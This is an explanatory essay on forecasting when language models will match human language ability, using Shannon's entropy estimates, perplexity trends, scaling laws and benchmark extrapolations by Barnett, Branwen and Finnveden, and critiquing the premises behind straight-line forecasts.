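# Extrapolating the gap between machine and human language ability

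## The straight-line argument and its four premises

Forecasts of when computers will match people at language often rest on one procedure. A forecaster picks a scale, finds where machines and people stand on it, and treats the difference as the distance left to cover. The forecaster then uses older machines to estimate how fast that distance has been shrinking, and divides the distance by the speed to get a date. Forecasters have done this with scores for predicting text, scores on language tests, and even experts' impressions of how far their field has come.

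The arithmetic takes a minute. Whether the date means anything depends on what the scale measures, so the scales come first.

### What forecasters measure

The machines in question are language models, programs that give a probability to each possible next piece of text. In an example from *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text begins "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", and a sensible model gives "blue", "green" and "clear" a good chance of coming next and "refrigerator" almost none. Engineers train today's large models to make this prediction over enormous amounts of text. A model can also write by picking a likely next word, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

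The pieces of text are tokens, and a token is a word or part of a word. A model that wasn't trained on the word "lower" can handle it as "low" plus "er". In *Words and Tokens*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) put typical vocabularies at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens and show that small differences can change how a word is split. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, "anyhow" in mid-sentence is one token, while "Anyhow" at the start of a sentence is two. As a rule of thumb, an English word is about 1.4 tokens.

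The usual score for prediction is the cross-entropy loss, or simply loss: the model's average surprise at real text. "Surprise" has an exact meaning here. If the model gave probability $p$ to the token that actually came next, its surprise is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a token with a probability of one half costs 1 bit and a token with a probability of one eighth costs 3. Over a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 P(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1}),$$

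and lower is better. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, 2 to the power of the loss. It has a handy reading as the number of equally likely options among which the model is, in effect, choosing.

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a toy language of three words, "red", "green" and "blue", and the test text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of exactly 3, which is a loss of 1.58 bits. A model that gives "red" 0.8 and the others 0.1 each does better on this text, with a perplexity of 1.89 and a loss of 0.92 bits. They also report results for three simple models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on another 1.5 million. The models differ only in how many preceding words they use. The losses in the last column follow from the perplexities.

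| Preceding words used | Perplexity | Loss (bits per word) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 962 | 9.9 |
| One | 170 | 7.4 |
| Two | 109 | 6.8 |

The first improvement is thirteen times as large as the second in perplexity, but about four times as large in bits. Both columns describe the same models, so a line drawn through such figures depends on which column is used.

Loss per token is comparable only between models with identical vocabularies, because a model that splits text into smaller pieces is predicting different units. Loss on real text also cannot fall to zero, since even a perfect predictor would not know for certain what a writer will put next. The loss it would still have is the entropy of English.

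Benchmarks try to measure what most people mean by a machine's language ability, which is something other than prediction. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. One well-known kind gives the model a sentence in which Robert wakes at nine, Samuel wakes at six, and "he" has less time to get ready for school. The model earns a point for identifying "he" as Robert. Random guessing gets about 50% on two-way questions like this and 25% on questions with four answers, so the useful part of the scale starts well above zero. Lower perplexity usually goes with better results on practical tasks, but Jurafsky and Martin caution that it does not guarantee them and advise testing the model on the task itself.

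The human baseline is the score a particular group of people got on a benchmark under stated conditions. If fifty paid volunteers average 90%, the baseline is 90% for those volunteers, at that pay and in the time they had.

Forecasters often plot scores against training compute, which drives their rise, and bring in dates later. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. A common estimate is 6 times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of training tokens. For 1.5 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, that gives $6 \times 1.5\times10^{9} \times 3\times10^{11} = 2.7\times10^{21}$ FLOP.

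Because these figures differ between models by factors of a thousand or more, they call for a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications. The step from $10^{21}$ to $10^{22}$ is as wide as the step from $10^{22}$ to $10^{23}$, although the second takes ten times as many additional operations. So a straight line on such a graph means that each further gain of the same size takes a multiple of the additional operations the last one took.

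### From a score to a date

On an invented benchmark with four answers to each question, guessing scores 25 and people score 90, a gap of 65 points. Last year's best model scored 47, closing 22 points of the gap, or 34%. This year's best model scored 60, closing 35 points, or 54%.

Placing a model at 54% is interpolation, which means estimating between known points, and it does not predict future performance. The figure depends on the score chosen as the top of the scale. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), a forecast from the benchmark scores of eight language models, Finnveden rescaled scores so that guessing was 0 and the maximum possible score was 1. On a scale like that, with 100 as the maximum, this year's model gets 35/75, or 47%, and people get 87%.

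Extrapolation means estimating beyond the last known point. The best score rose by 13 points in a year and has 30 to go, so if it keeps to the line it reaches the human baseline in 30/13, or about 2.3, years. In symbols, with $H$ for the human baseline and $S$ for the scores,

$$t = \frac{H - S_{\text{this year}}}{S_{\text{this year}} - S_{\text{last year}}}.$$

The denominator of that fraction is the difference between two noisy scores. If last year's model had scored 50, which might easily have happened with a fresh batch of questions, the wait would be 3 years; if it had scored 44, the wait would be 1.9 years. The line also has to extend more than twice as far beyond the data as the data span. Finnveden, working with eight models rather than the two in this example, warned that extrapolations of this kind get much less reliable the further they extend.

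The straight-line argument can be made without a benchmark. Between 2012 and 2017, the economist Robin Hanson asked roughly fifteen AI researchers how far their own subfields had come in twenty years, as a share of the whole distance to human ability. His own answer, for the area he knew best, was 5–10%. If progress continues at the same rate, 5% in twenty years leaves another 380 years, and 10% leaves another 180. *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (AI Impacts, 2020) applies this calculation to the answers of Hanson's respondents and of 107 machine-learning researchers from AI Impacts' own 2016 survey. The reasoning is the same linear extrapolation, though it concerns human-level AI in general, with language processing as one subfield among many.

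Counted from 2020, the median wait was 372 years on the answers Hanson had collected and 36 years on those from the 2016 survey. Within the 2016 survey, the eight people with at least twenty years in their subfield implied 142 years, and the 69 people with less than ten years implied 24. Eight people is a small sample, but AI Impacts has a plausible explanation that most of the progress was recent, so veterans were averaging over slow decades that newcomers never saw. Consistent with this, two thirds of the 2016 respondents thought that progress in their subfield was accelerating. A straight-line extrapolation needs a single speed, but the estimated speed depends on how far back one starts measuring.

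### The four premises

AI Impacts set out its own assumptions openly: progress would go on at its past average rate, and human-level AI would arrive when the median subfield got there. For a language score the list is a little longer. "Human level in 2.3 years" follows from the invented scores only if all of these hold:

1. Equal steps in score are equal steps in ability. This is false if, say, the 13 points from 47 to 60 came from easy questions and the 13 points below 90 come from much harder ones.
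2. Human level is a fixed point on the scale. This is false if other people, or the same people with more time or better pay, would score 80 or 97.
3. Past progress has a known shape, and that shape will continue. This is false if the scores so far fit a bending curve as well as they fit a straight line, or if the trend breaks.
4. The inputs that drove progress will keep growing. This is false if money, chips, training text or new ideas stop arriving at the old rate.

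The claim that a model has closed 54% of the gap in ability depends only on premises 1 and 2, but the predicted date depends on all four. Someone who only wants to know when the score will reach 90, not how much ability that score represents, could in principle drop premise 1, though the line is likely to bend if the test's last questions are the hardest.

Premise 4 is the easiest to overlook, because a graph of scores against years does not show it. Suppose the 13 points came entirely from using ten times as much training compute, and the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Gaining the remaining 30 points would then take $10^{30/13}$, or about 200, times this year's compute within 2.3 years. The line on the graph looks the same whether or not anyone can pay for that. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which forecasts when AI could transform the economy, instead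 projects algorithmic progress, investment and hardware efficiency separately and derives its dates from them.

A false premise can move the date in either direction. The gap will take longer than 2.3 years to close if the last questions are harder than the earlier ones, but it may close sooner if spending on training speeds up.

### Four meanings of "language ability"

The straight-line argument rests on the premise that there is a single gap to measure. "Language ability" can mean predicting text, passing tests, holding a conversation or learning a language. A machine can be close to human level at one of these and far from it at another, so a date extrapolated for one does not apply to the others.

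In text prediction, the gap is the model's loss minus the loss of people playing the same guessing game, measured in bits. On tests, the gap is measured in points, as in the invented benchmark, and it varies from test to test.

The usual measure of conversational ability is the impression a program leaves on the person talking to it. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns. It turned a phrase of the form "I need X" into a question about what getting X would mean. Jurafsky and Martin recount that many of its users came to believe it really understood them. If the measure is whether users feel understood, the gap had nearly closed for those users in 1966. But ELIZA didn't assign probabilities to upcoming words, so a loss could not be calculated for it, and its few conversational patterns would not have helped on a reading test.

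Learning a language is also different, because it concerns how much language the learner needs before it can do any of these things. The eight models in Finnveden's data each trained on 300 billion tokens, or about 210 billion words. Reading those words aloud at 150 a minute, day and night, would take about 2,700 years, while a child learns to talk in a few years.

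## Extending the trend in text prediction to a human value

Text prediction looks like the easiest place to try the straight-line argument, because a model's loss is an exact number and researchers have published record scores on the same test texts for years. The human value is harder to find. People don't give a probability to every possible next word, so nobody can calculate their loss the way one calculates a model's. Forecasters have had to estimate it indirectly, and most of their methods trace back to an experiment that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published in 1951.

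### Shannon's guessing game

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon wanted to estimate the entropy of English, the loss that even a perfect predictor would still have. He approached it in steps. Let $F_N$ be the average uncertainty about the next letter for someone who knows the $N-1$ letters before it and the true statistics of the language:

$$F_N = -\sum_{i,j} p(b_i, j)\,\log_2 p(j \mid b_i)$$

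Here $b_i$ is a block of $N-1$ letters and $j$ is the letter after it. $p(b_i, j)$ is how often the two occur together, and $p(j \mid b_i)$ is how often $j$ follows that block. The formula for $F_N$ is the loss formula with true frequencies in place of a model's probabilities. The entropy is the limit of $F_N$ as $N$ grows.

For short blocks of letters, Shannon could look up the frequencies in published tables, which stopped at triples. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.70 bits. Accounting for letter frequencies lowers this to 4.14 bits, pair frequencies to 3.56, and triple frequencies to about 3.3. English speakers have absorbed much longer patterns than the tables held, so Shannon drew on that knowledge by having people guess the next letter.

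Shannon showed a subject the beginning of a passage and asked them to guess the next letter, counting the space as a 27th letter. The subject could consult frequency tables and a dictionary, and kept guessing until they got it right. Shannon recorded the number of guesses. He used 100 passages of 15 letters from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, and also ran a similar test in which the subject knew the preceding 100 letters. In that test, the first guess was right 80% of the time.

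The step from guesses to bits rests on a thought experiment. An identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could rebuild the passage from the list of guess numbers alone. The list therefore carries as much information as the text. If $q_i$ is the share of letters that took $i$ guesses, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{27} i\,(q_i - q_{i+1})\log_2 i \;\le\; F_N \;\le\; -\sum_{i=1}^{27} q_i \log_2 q_i .$$

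A hypothetical example shows why the answer is a range. Suppose the first guess is right 80% of the time and the second guess is right whenever the first is wrong. Two situations could produce these guess numbers. If the odds were 80 to 20 at every letter, the average would be 0.72 bits per letter, the upper bound. If 60% of the letters were certain and the other 40% were toss-ups between two candidates, the first guess would still be right 80% of the time. But each toss-up would carry 1 bit, so the average would be 0.4 bits per letter, the lower bound.

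For a reader who knows 100 letters, Shannon's bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Both are rough. In theory, neither should rise as the guesser sees more text, but sampling noise made his upper bound rise from 2.2 bits with five letters known to 2.8 with six, then fall to 1.8 with seven. He also proved the lower bound only for a perfect guesser, and relied on "rough calculations" to argue that it held for a human one.

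*A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English* (Cover and King, 1978) pointed out that more guessing would not have closed the range. Cover and King had people bet on the next letter instead. At odds of 27 for 1, a gambler who always has half the money on the right letter multiplies it by 13.5 each time, which corresponds to an entropy of 1 bit. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) reports that betting on Shannon's text gave an upper bound of 1.25 bits, very close to his. Mahoney later played Shannon's guessing game with computer models of known entropy, and concluded in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* that the true value was 1.1 bits or less.

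The bigger problem for forecasting is that the range bounds the entropy of English given the previous 100 letters, not how well people predict text. The experiment used a person's guesses only to estimate that entropy. A forecaster who takes 0.6 as "human level" is requiring machines to match the lowest estimate of a perfect predictor's score.

### From characters to words

Shannon's figures are in bits per character, while papers on language models mostly report perplexity per word. If a word takes up $c$ characters on average, then

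$$\text{word perplexity} = 2^{\,c \,\times\, \text{bits per character}}.$$

For the Penn Treebank, a long-used test text, $c$ is about 5.6. Shannon's lower bound is then $0.6 \times 5.6 = 3.36$ bits per word, or a perplexity of $2^{3.36} \approx 10$. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, had a perplexity of 20.5 on it. That is $\log_2 20.5 = 4.36$ bits per word, or about 0.78 bits per character, which is well inside Shannon's range.

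Perplexity is exponential in bits, so small differences in bits per character look large when converted. Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits becomes a range of about 10 to 155 in perplexity, the unit that most papers use. Changing the human value from 0.6 to 0.7 bits raises the target perplexity from 10 to 15. The conversion also depends on word length. At 5.1 characters a word, a common average for English, 0.6 bits is a perplexity of 8.3. Shannon's 27-character alphabet had no capitals, digits or punctuation, which a model has to predict in ordinary text.

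### A human value from strangers' ratings

Shen, Oualil and colleagues (2017), in *Estimation of gap between current language models and human performance*, tried to estimate human perplexity without asking people to predict anything. They reasoned that if a model predicts as well as a person, its sentences should pass for human ones. They trained 24 models, ranging from simple counts of word sequences to the best neural networks they could fit on their hardware, on newspaper text from the One Billion Word Benchmark. They then cut 400 test sentences off after eight words and had each model finish them by always adding its most probable next word. One of the counting models continued "Wednesday was the first day at school for" with "the first time in the first time in the", while the original newspaper sentence went on to name a set of quadruplets.

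In an online survey, 288 native speakers rated the sentences on a four-point scale from clearly unhuman to clearly human. A model's score was the number of its sentences rated clearly human divided by the number rated clearly unhuman. The weakest model had a perplexity of 303 and a score of 0.11, and the best had a perplexity of 33.6 and a score of 3.51. The newspaper's own sentences scored 7.95. Shen and colleagues fitted a cubic curve to the scores against the logarithm of perplexity and extended it until it reached 7.95, at a perplexity of 12.

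The curve fits the 24 models well, but more than half of the rise to 7.95 lies beyond the best of them, where a cubic can take almost any shape. The scores are also noisy. One network with a perplexity of 35.9 scored only 1.54, while another with a worse perplexity of 45.3 scored 2.39. Shen and colleagues found some support in Shannon's lower bound, which they converted to a perplexity of 11.8. The same conversion puts his upper bound at about 140, so nearly any plausible answer would have fallen within his range.

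Shen and colleagues' abstract also forecasts that language models need "about 10 to 20 more years" of research to reach human performance, which from 2017 means 2027 to 2037. The paper doesn't derive this forecast, which is presumably based on how quickly the points had moved on its graphs, where each kind of model is labeled with the year researchers first used it. Shen and colleagues called the work preliminary and regarded 12 as a minimum standard for a perfect model, since the raters had marked quite a few of the newspaper's real sentences as clearly unhuman.

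### Eight lines and eight dates

In *Forecasting progress in language models* (2021), Matthew Barnett made the straight-line argument in its simplest form. He collected record scores from Papers With Code, a website where researchers submitted results, and kept the test texts with at least five record-setting papers and at least one result from 2020 or later. For each text, he fitted a straight line to the scores in bits per character and calculated when it would cross Shannon's 0.6.

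He did this in two ways. The first used one point for each new record, placed at its publication date. The second used one point every 14 days, placed at whatever the record then was, so a record that stood for a year counted 26 times. These are the crossing dates, with the median and mean of the second column worked out from the dates above them:

| Test text | One point per record | One point every 14 days |
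|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | Nov 2021 | Sep 2022 |
| Text8 | Mar 2022 | Mar 2025 |
| WikiText-2 | Jun 2022 | Oct 2024 |
| enwik8 | Jun 2022 | Feb 2023 |
| Hutter Prize | Jun 2022 | Mar 2025 |
| Penn Treebank, by word | Jul 2024 | Sep 2024 |
| One Billion Word | Jan 2029 | Apr 2027 |
| Penn Treebank, by character | Nov 2034 | Apr 2035 |
| Median | Jun 2022 | Dec 2024 |
| Mean | Dec 2024 | Jan 2026 |

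Barnett concluded that either the trends would soon break or human-level language models would probably arrive within a decade or two. His model's central estimate for their arrival was the mid-2020s.

The thirteen years between the first date and the last make it doubtful that each line measures the same approach to human ability. The texts differ in difficulty, but the Penn Treebank appears twice, crossing in 2024 when scored by word and in 2034 when scored by character. A reader's skill on that text is the same in either unit. The two rows have different histories of records, including how many groups were competing, when they started, and how they prepared the text. A commenter on Barnett's post also raised the problem of differing vocabularies, and added that perplexity is sensitive to how researchers prepare the text.

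The summary dates are no more reliable. With the same data, using one point every two weeks instead of one per record moves the median by two and a half years. Leaving out the character-level Penn Treebank moves the first mean from December 2024 to July 2023.

Barnett acknowledged most of this. He said that the model was not his considered view and that he had "blindly used linear regression". He also said that the user-submitted records were unreliable and incomplete, and that many recent ones came from models with extra training data, which arguably counts as cheating. He had not estimated the entropy of each text, but had tried values near Shannon's seventy-year-old figure. He also acknowledged that a model with no gap left between its loss and the entropy of English would, strictly speaking, be superhuman.

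To reassure readers, Barnett reported that moving the human value anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8 bits changed each date by a few years at most. But this is a reason for doubt, because a line that falls from 0.8 to 0.4 in a few years takes only as long again to reach zero. Loss on real text can't reach zero, so the lines had to bend, and the only open question was whether they would bend before or after 0.6. Other curves handle this lower limit better, but they require choices of their own.

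### What happened to the lines

The best check on a single line comes from the forecasting site Metaculus (2021), which asked its users to predict the record low perplexity on WikiText-103 as of mid-February 2023. WikiText-103 is a set of Wikipedia articles, and its line had the earliest crossing date of the eight. The record turned out to be 14.8. At 5.6 characters a word, Barnett's line predicted a perplexity of about 10 by November 2021, or by September 2022 on the second method. The 26 people who answered in early 2021 were much closer, with a joint forecast of 15.5.

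The comparison is inexact. Barnett's threshold was in bits per character and Metaculus used perplexity per word, so the conversion depends on the average word length in those articles. More importantly, Metaculus excluded models with extra training data, while Barnett's records seem to have included them. Extra data helps, so the record could have been lower than 14.8 without that restriction. The trend line clearly missed under Metaculus's rules, but this result doesn't test it under Barnett's.

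The figures are close together when converted to common units. All the conversions assume 5.6 characters per word, and the rows come from different texts, so their order is only approximate.

| | Word perplexity | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon's lower bound | 10 | 0.60 |
| Human value of Shen and colleagues | 12 | 0.64 |
| Best on WikiText-103, February 2023, no extra data | 14.8 | 0.69 |
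| GPT-3 on the Penn Treebank, 2020 | 20.5 | 0.78 |
| Best model of Shen and colleagues, 2017 | 33.6 | 0.91 |
| Shannon's upper bound | 155 | 1.30 |

Another commenter on Barnett's post preferred to measure lossless compression, meaning how small a program can make a file and still restore it exactly. This avoids the trouble with vocabularies, because everyone starts from the same file. According to *Know Your Limits* (2025), compressors built on the same kind of neural network as GPT-3 need 0.85 bits per byte on Wikipedia text, compared with 2.58 for the common program gzip. Several of Barnett's lines for Wikipedia text had passed 0.6 by the end of 2022. This comparison is also imprecise, because those compressors ran on fairly modest hardware.

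The lowest achievable loss also turned out to depend on the length of context and the kind of text. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports losses for four open models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. On web text, the losses are within Shannon's bounds when the models are given 100 characters of context. They keep falling as the context grows to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. On poetry, the losses are higher and do seem to level off.

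English has no single entropy value for a trend to approach, because its entropy depends on the kind of text and on how much of it the predictor has already read. Shannon wrote that structure across paragraphs and chapters might lower his estimate, and that the figures become more erratic at such lengths. His estimate of 0.6 is for a reader who has seen the previous 100 letters, while a model may have seen thousands.

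Someone who thinks language models reached human level around the end of 2024 could still count Barnett's mean date as accurate. That would be generous, because the mean averages the dates from two trend lines, one of which had already proved wrong, at least by Metaculus' rules, while the other has until 2034 to come true. Barnett soon took a different approach. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) asked how much training would make a model's output indistinguishable from a person's, which does not require a value for human perplexity.

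### Two million times GPT-3

A year before Barnett's post, the essayist Gwern Branwen (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, had extrapolated along training compute rather than time. OpenAI's researchers had found that the loss of their models followed a scaling law, a fitted formula that gives loss as a function of model size, data or compute. For GPT-3 and its smaller siblings it was

$$L = 2.57 \times C^{-0.048},$$

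with the loss $L$ in nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits) and the compute $C$ in petaflop/s-days, units of about $8.6\times10^{19}$ FLOP. GPT-3 used 3,640 of these units, which gives a loss of 1.73. Because the exponent is so small, cutting the loss in half takes about two million times as much compute.

The weakest step in the argument is Branwen's reason for thinking that GPT-3's error had to halve to reach the human level. The only test he could find with figures for both GPT-3 and people was LAMBADA, in which the model has to supply a missing word. GPT-3's perplexity on it was 3.0, or 1.92 when it first saw some worked examples. OpenAI had put human perplexity at "1–2" without giving a source. Branwen's best guess from these figures was that GPT-3 made about twice the error of a person.

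GPT-3 scored 1.58 bits without examples and 0.94 bits with them, and the human range is 0 to 1 bit. If the human value is 1 bit, GPT-3 with examples had already overtaken people. A value of 0 would mean that people never make an error, and no amount of compute on a curve like this would match them.

Branwen assumed that the factor of two from LAMBADA also applied to web text in general, which put human loss at 0.86. He then solved the formula for the compute needed to reach that loss and got 2.2 million times GPT-3's, or about $7\times10^{29}$ FLOP. He estimated when this would be reached in two ways. If the compute used in the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would reach that level in 2027, after 22 doublings. The second estimate used cost. GPT-3 had cost roughly \$5 million, so a human-level model would have cost on the order of \$10 trillion in 2020. If the cost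 of a given level of performance kept halving every 16 months, that would fall to about \$1 billion in 2038. This later date also assumes that someone would spend that much.

Branwen prefaced the calculation with "If we irresponsibly extrapolate", and thought the 2027 date was itself a good reason to expect the compute trend to break. The result is unreliable because a small change in the guess about human loss changes it greatly. If GPT-3's loss were 1.5 times the human loss, matching humans would take about 4,700 times GPT-3's compute, and the billion-dollar date would be 2026. If it were 2.5 times, matching them would take nearly 200 million times the compute, and the date would be around 2046.

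The main text of the same essay gives a second human value, about 0.7 bits per character, which contradicts the first. GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats per token equals 2.5 bits per token. Dividing by the average number of characters per token, as *LLMZip* (2023) does for its own entropy estimates, converts this to bits per character. Scheibner and colleagues found averages of between 3.6 and 4.8 characters per token for current models, depending on the text. At 4 characters per token, GPT-3 achieves 0.62 bits per character, so by Branwen's second value it was already ahead of people in 2020. His first value, a human loss of 0.86 nats per token, converts to 0.31 bits per character, and by the extrapolated trend GPT-3 would have needed two million times as much compute to reach it.

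The confusion probably came partly from mixed units. Branwen wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second is in nats. In bits, the loss fell from 3.3 to 2.5, a drop of about a quarter.

Branwen's argument for tracking the loss depends on which human value is right. Branwen held that a model must reason and know about the world to remove the last fractions of a bit, so a model with a person's loss would need a person's understanding. In *Where is human level on text prediction*, an online discussion from 2020, one participant objected that GPT-3 plainly lacked human-level logic and knowledge of the world, so if it already predicted text as well as people, good prediction does not bring those abilities with it. Later measurements suggest that it did. *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger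 and colleagues, 2024) found people worse at the task than even GPT-2-large.

Finnveden, who published a forecast from benchmark scores the same year, raised three objections to Branwen's extrapolation at the time. The human figure for LAMBADA had no source. Branwen applied the rate at which GPT-3's loss on general text fell with scale, but its loss on LAMBADA was falling much faster, so the remaining distance looked longer than LAMBADA's own trend implied. Branwen also extended the scaling law past the point where researchers expected it to change, without adjusting for this, which would make the distance look too short.

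Finnveden estimated that about $10^{27}$ FLOP, some 3,000 times GPT-3's compute, might reduce models' error rate to that of paid online workers on the benchmarks most like next-word prediction. Matching those workers on LAMBADA would take about $10^{30}$ FLOP, close to Branwen's figure, only if progress on that benchmark slowed to the rate for general text.

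## Predicting test scores from training compute

Branwen's extrapolation produced a loss, and readers had to guess what a model with that loss could do. Finnveden and many later forecasters added a second step to predict test scores. They first use a scaling law to predict the loss a training run will reach, then convert that loss to a score using a curve fitted to models with known scores.

### From compute to loss, and from loss to score

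The first step uses the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$. Many forecasters take their formula from DeepMind's 2022 paper on Chinchilla, a language model:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The loss $L$ is in nats per token. Scaling cannot reduce the 1.69. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, one due to the model's limited size and the other to its limited training text. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00. PaLM, a Google model from 2022, had 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens, and took about eight times as much compute as GPT-3. Its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.04 + 0.19 = 1.92. That is only 4% lower than GPT-3's, but the reducible part is a quarter lower.

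Most of GPT-3's reducible loss comes from training on too little text. By the same formula, a model with about 15 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens would have reached the same loss with a third of the compute. Forecasters therefore often use scaled compute, the least compute that could have produced a model's loss. This puts models with very different ratios of parameters to text on one axis.

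The second step usually takes the form of an S-shaped logistic curve:

$$S = b + \frac{a}{1+e^{k(L-L_0)}}$$

Here $S$ is the score, $b$ is the score from guessing, $a+b$ is the ceiling, $L_0$ is the loss at which the score is halfway between $b$ and $a+b$, and $k$ sets how steep the curve is.

The first step can go wrong if the scaling law fails outside the range of models it was fitted to, or if the forecaster has the wrong $N$ and $D$. Developers no longer publish these numbers for most leading models. Forecasters also can't mix losses from groups that used different text and tokens. For example, GPT-3's loss is 2.00 here but 1.73 by Branwen's formula.

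The second step can magnify those errors. On a test with four answers per question, $b$ is 25 and $a$ is 75. If $k$ is 10, the score changes by $ak/4$, or 187.5 points per nat, in the middle of the curve. An error of 0.02 nats in the loss then moves the predicted score by nearly 4 points, while the whole difference in loss between GPT-3 and PaLM corresponds to only about 14 points. At the bottom of the curve, where all the models are close to guessing, their scores give almost no information about where $L_0$ lies. Two models with the same loss can also get different scores, because loss is averaged over all the text and a test draws on a small part of it.

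### Finnveden's eight models

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* came out before the Chinchilla formula but follows the same two steps. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper gave benchmark scores for eight models of different sizes. Finnveden chose not to plot score against size because all eight had trained on the same amount of text. Under the scaling laws of the time, that was far more text than the small models could use efficiently, so they were unusually good for their size. A line through all eight would have understated how much scores improve when model size and training text grow together.

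He instead plotted scores against each model's loss, on a logarithmic axis. This assumes that a small model trained on plenty of text and a large model trained on little text do equally well on tests if their losses are equal.

The scores were "few-shot", meaning the prompt included up to 100 worked examples before each question. Finnveden grouped the benchmarks into eleven categories, such as translation, reading comprehension and common sense, and normalised the scores. He partly guessed the maximum for the normalised scale. Where OpenAI had reported a human score, he set the maximum about 5% above it. For translation he found no good figure and chose 55 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones.

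He also averaged over categories rather than individual benchmarks. Arithmetic had ten benchmarks, while the average category had about four and a half, so a late jump in arithmetic had made OpenAI's overall average seem to accelerate sharply. Weighting the categories equally removed most of that acceleration.

Most categories improved at similar and fairly steady rates, but three did not. On arithmetic and on a task of unscrambling letters, the smaller models made no progress and the largest ones improved very quickly. Finnveden thought this was because the tasks are narrow, so a model that has learned the method can apply it every time. The third exception was ANLI (Adversarial Natural Language Inference), which asks whether a statement is consistent with a passage. Its makers had paid workers to write questions that fooled a model, trained a new model on those questions, and repeated the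 process over three rounds. Only the full-size GPT-3 had begun to do better than guessing.

Finnveden fitted straight lines to every category except those three, and S-curves to every category except ANLI. The S-curves ran from 0 to 1 and were steepest at 0.5, so he only had to estimate their position and steepness from eight noisy points. He expected the straight lines to reach scores above 90% too early. He thought the S-curves were the better median guess, but more likely to rise too slowly than too fast, because the points showed little sign of curving yet.

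Converting loss back into compute was difficult because two scaling laws published by OpenAI contradicted each other beyond roughly a trillion parameters. One gave the best loss for a given amount of compute, and the other the loss for a given model size and amount of text. Beyond that size, the first law predicted losses that, according to the second, required more text than the compute could process even once. Finnveden used the second law, which was more pessimistic at that scale. For GPT-3, it gave a sixth of the compute that OpenAI had used. An alternative set of constants from the same OpenAI paper raised his final estimates by a factor of two to five.

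Near-optimal scores on the benchmarks seemed to require at least 1,000 times GPT-3's training compute, which would cost about \$1 billion at 2020 prices. Finnveden thought models would more likely than not reach such scores by 100,000 to a million times GPT-3's compute, at a cost of \$100 billion to \$1 trillion. He estimated that better software would cut this cost by about a factor of ten, after allowing for possible bottlenecks such as a shortage of text, and that five to ten years of cheaper hardware would cut it by roughly another factor of ten, to \$1–10 billion. He expected such a model to make it easy to automate work like customer service, but to remain much worse than people at many important tasks.

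### Testing the forecast on PaLM, PaLM-2 and GPT-4

Finnveden (2022) first checked the extrapolations in April 2022, adding Google's PaLM to the graph in *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*. The S-curves were still fitted only to the eight GPT-3 models. Google had not reported a comparable loss, so he worked out PaLM's position from its size and training text. PaLM's average score over all categories fell right on the curve. Scores for common sense and reading comprehension were also on trend, and those for SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language-understanding tests, were above it. Scores for question answering, pronoun puzzles and passage completion were below trend. Scores on ANLI, which he had declined to extrapolate, rose a great deal.

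Finnveden described the match in words, without giving errors in points. He didn't test the straight lines the same way, because he fitted them to PaLM's scores too when he redrew them, so this comparison doesn't show which of the two shapes came closer. He also thought the result for the average made the models look better than they were. PaLM appeared two years after GPT-3 and its developers claimed to have improved their methods, so it should have beaten a trend based on scale alone.

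By then the Chinchilla paper had also shown that OpenAI's scaling laws were a poor guide to dividing compute between parameters and text. It found that a model with ten times the parameters needed about ten times the text, rather than the roughly 5.5 times implied by the law Finnveden had used. Training this way reaches the same loss with less compute, so a forecast based on benchmark scores should move to an earlier date. One reader estimated from superimposed graphs that performance previously thought to require $10^{27}$ FLOP would now require $10^{25}$. Finnveden replied that this reduction was too large, since his extrapolation had already assumed faster growth in text than the reader's graph did.

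The same correction also pushed back a different forecast. In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra used a comparison with the human brain to estimate how many parameters a transformative AI would need, and then estimated how much compute it would take to train a model of that size. Training on more text per parameter takes more compute. When Finnveden put the new figures into his copy of Cotra's forecasting model, the median compute requirement rose by a factor of about 300.

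In 2023 Finnveden extended *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* to PaLM-2 and GPT-4, using the Chinchilla formula and curves fitted to both GPT-3 and PaLM. Google hadn't published PaLM-2's size, but the press reported leaked figures of 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion training tokens. Finnveden considered anything from $3.9\times10^{24}$ to $1.4\times10^{25}$ FLOP plausible. PaLM-2's average score was slightly above the trend at the lower figure and slightly below it at the higher one.

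The comparison for GPT-4 was even more limited, because OpenAI had released few-shot scores on only four of the more than twenty benchmarks. Assuming an outside estimate of $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP for its training compute, GPT-4's average score on the four matched the trend. It did better than predicted on grade-school science questions, worse on pronoun puzzles and reading questions that require arithmetic, and as predicted on choosing sensible endings for everyday scenes. Finnveden had again expected better methods to put it above the trend.

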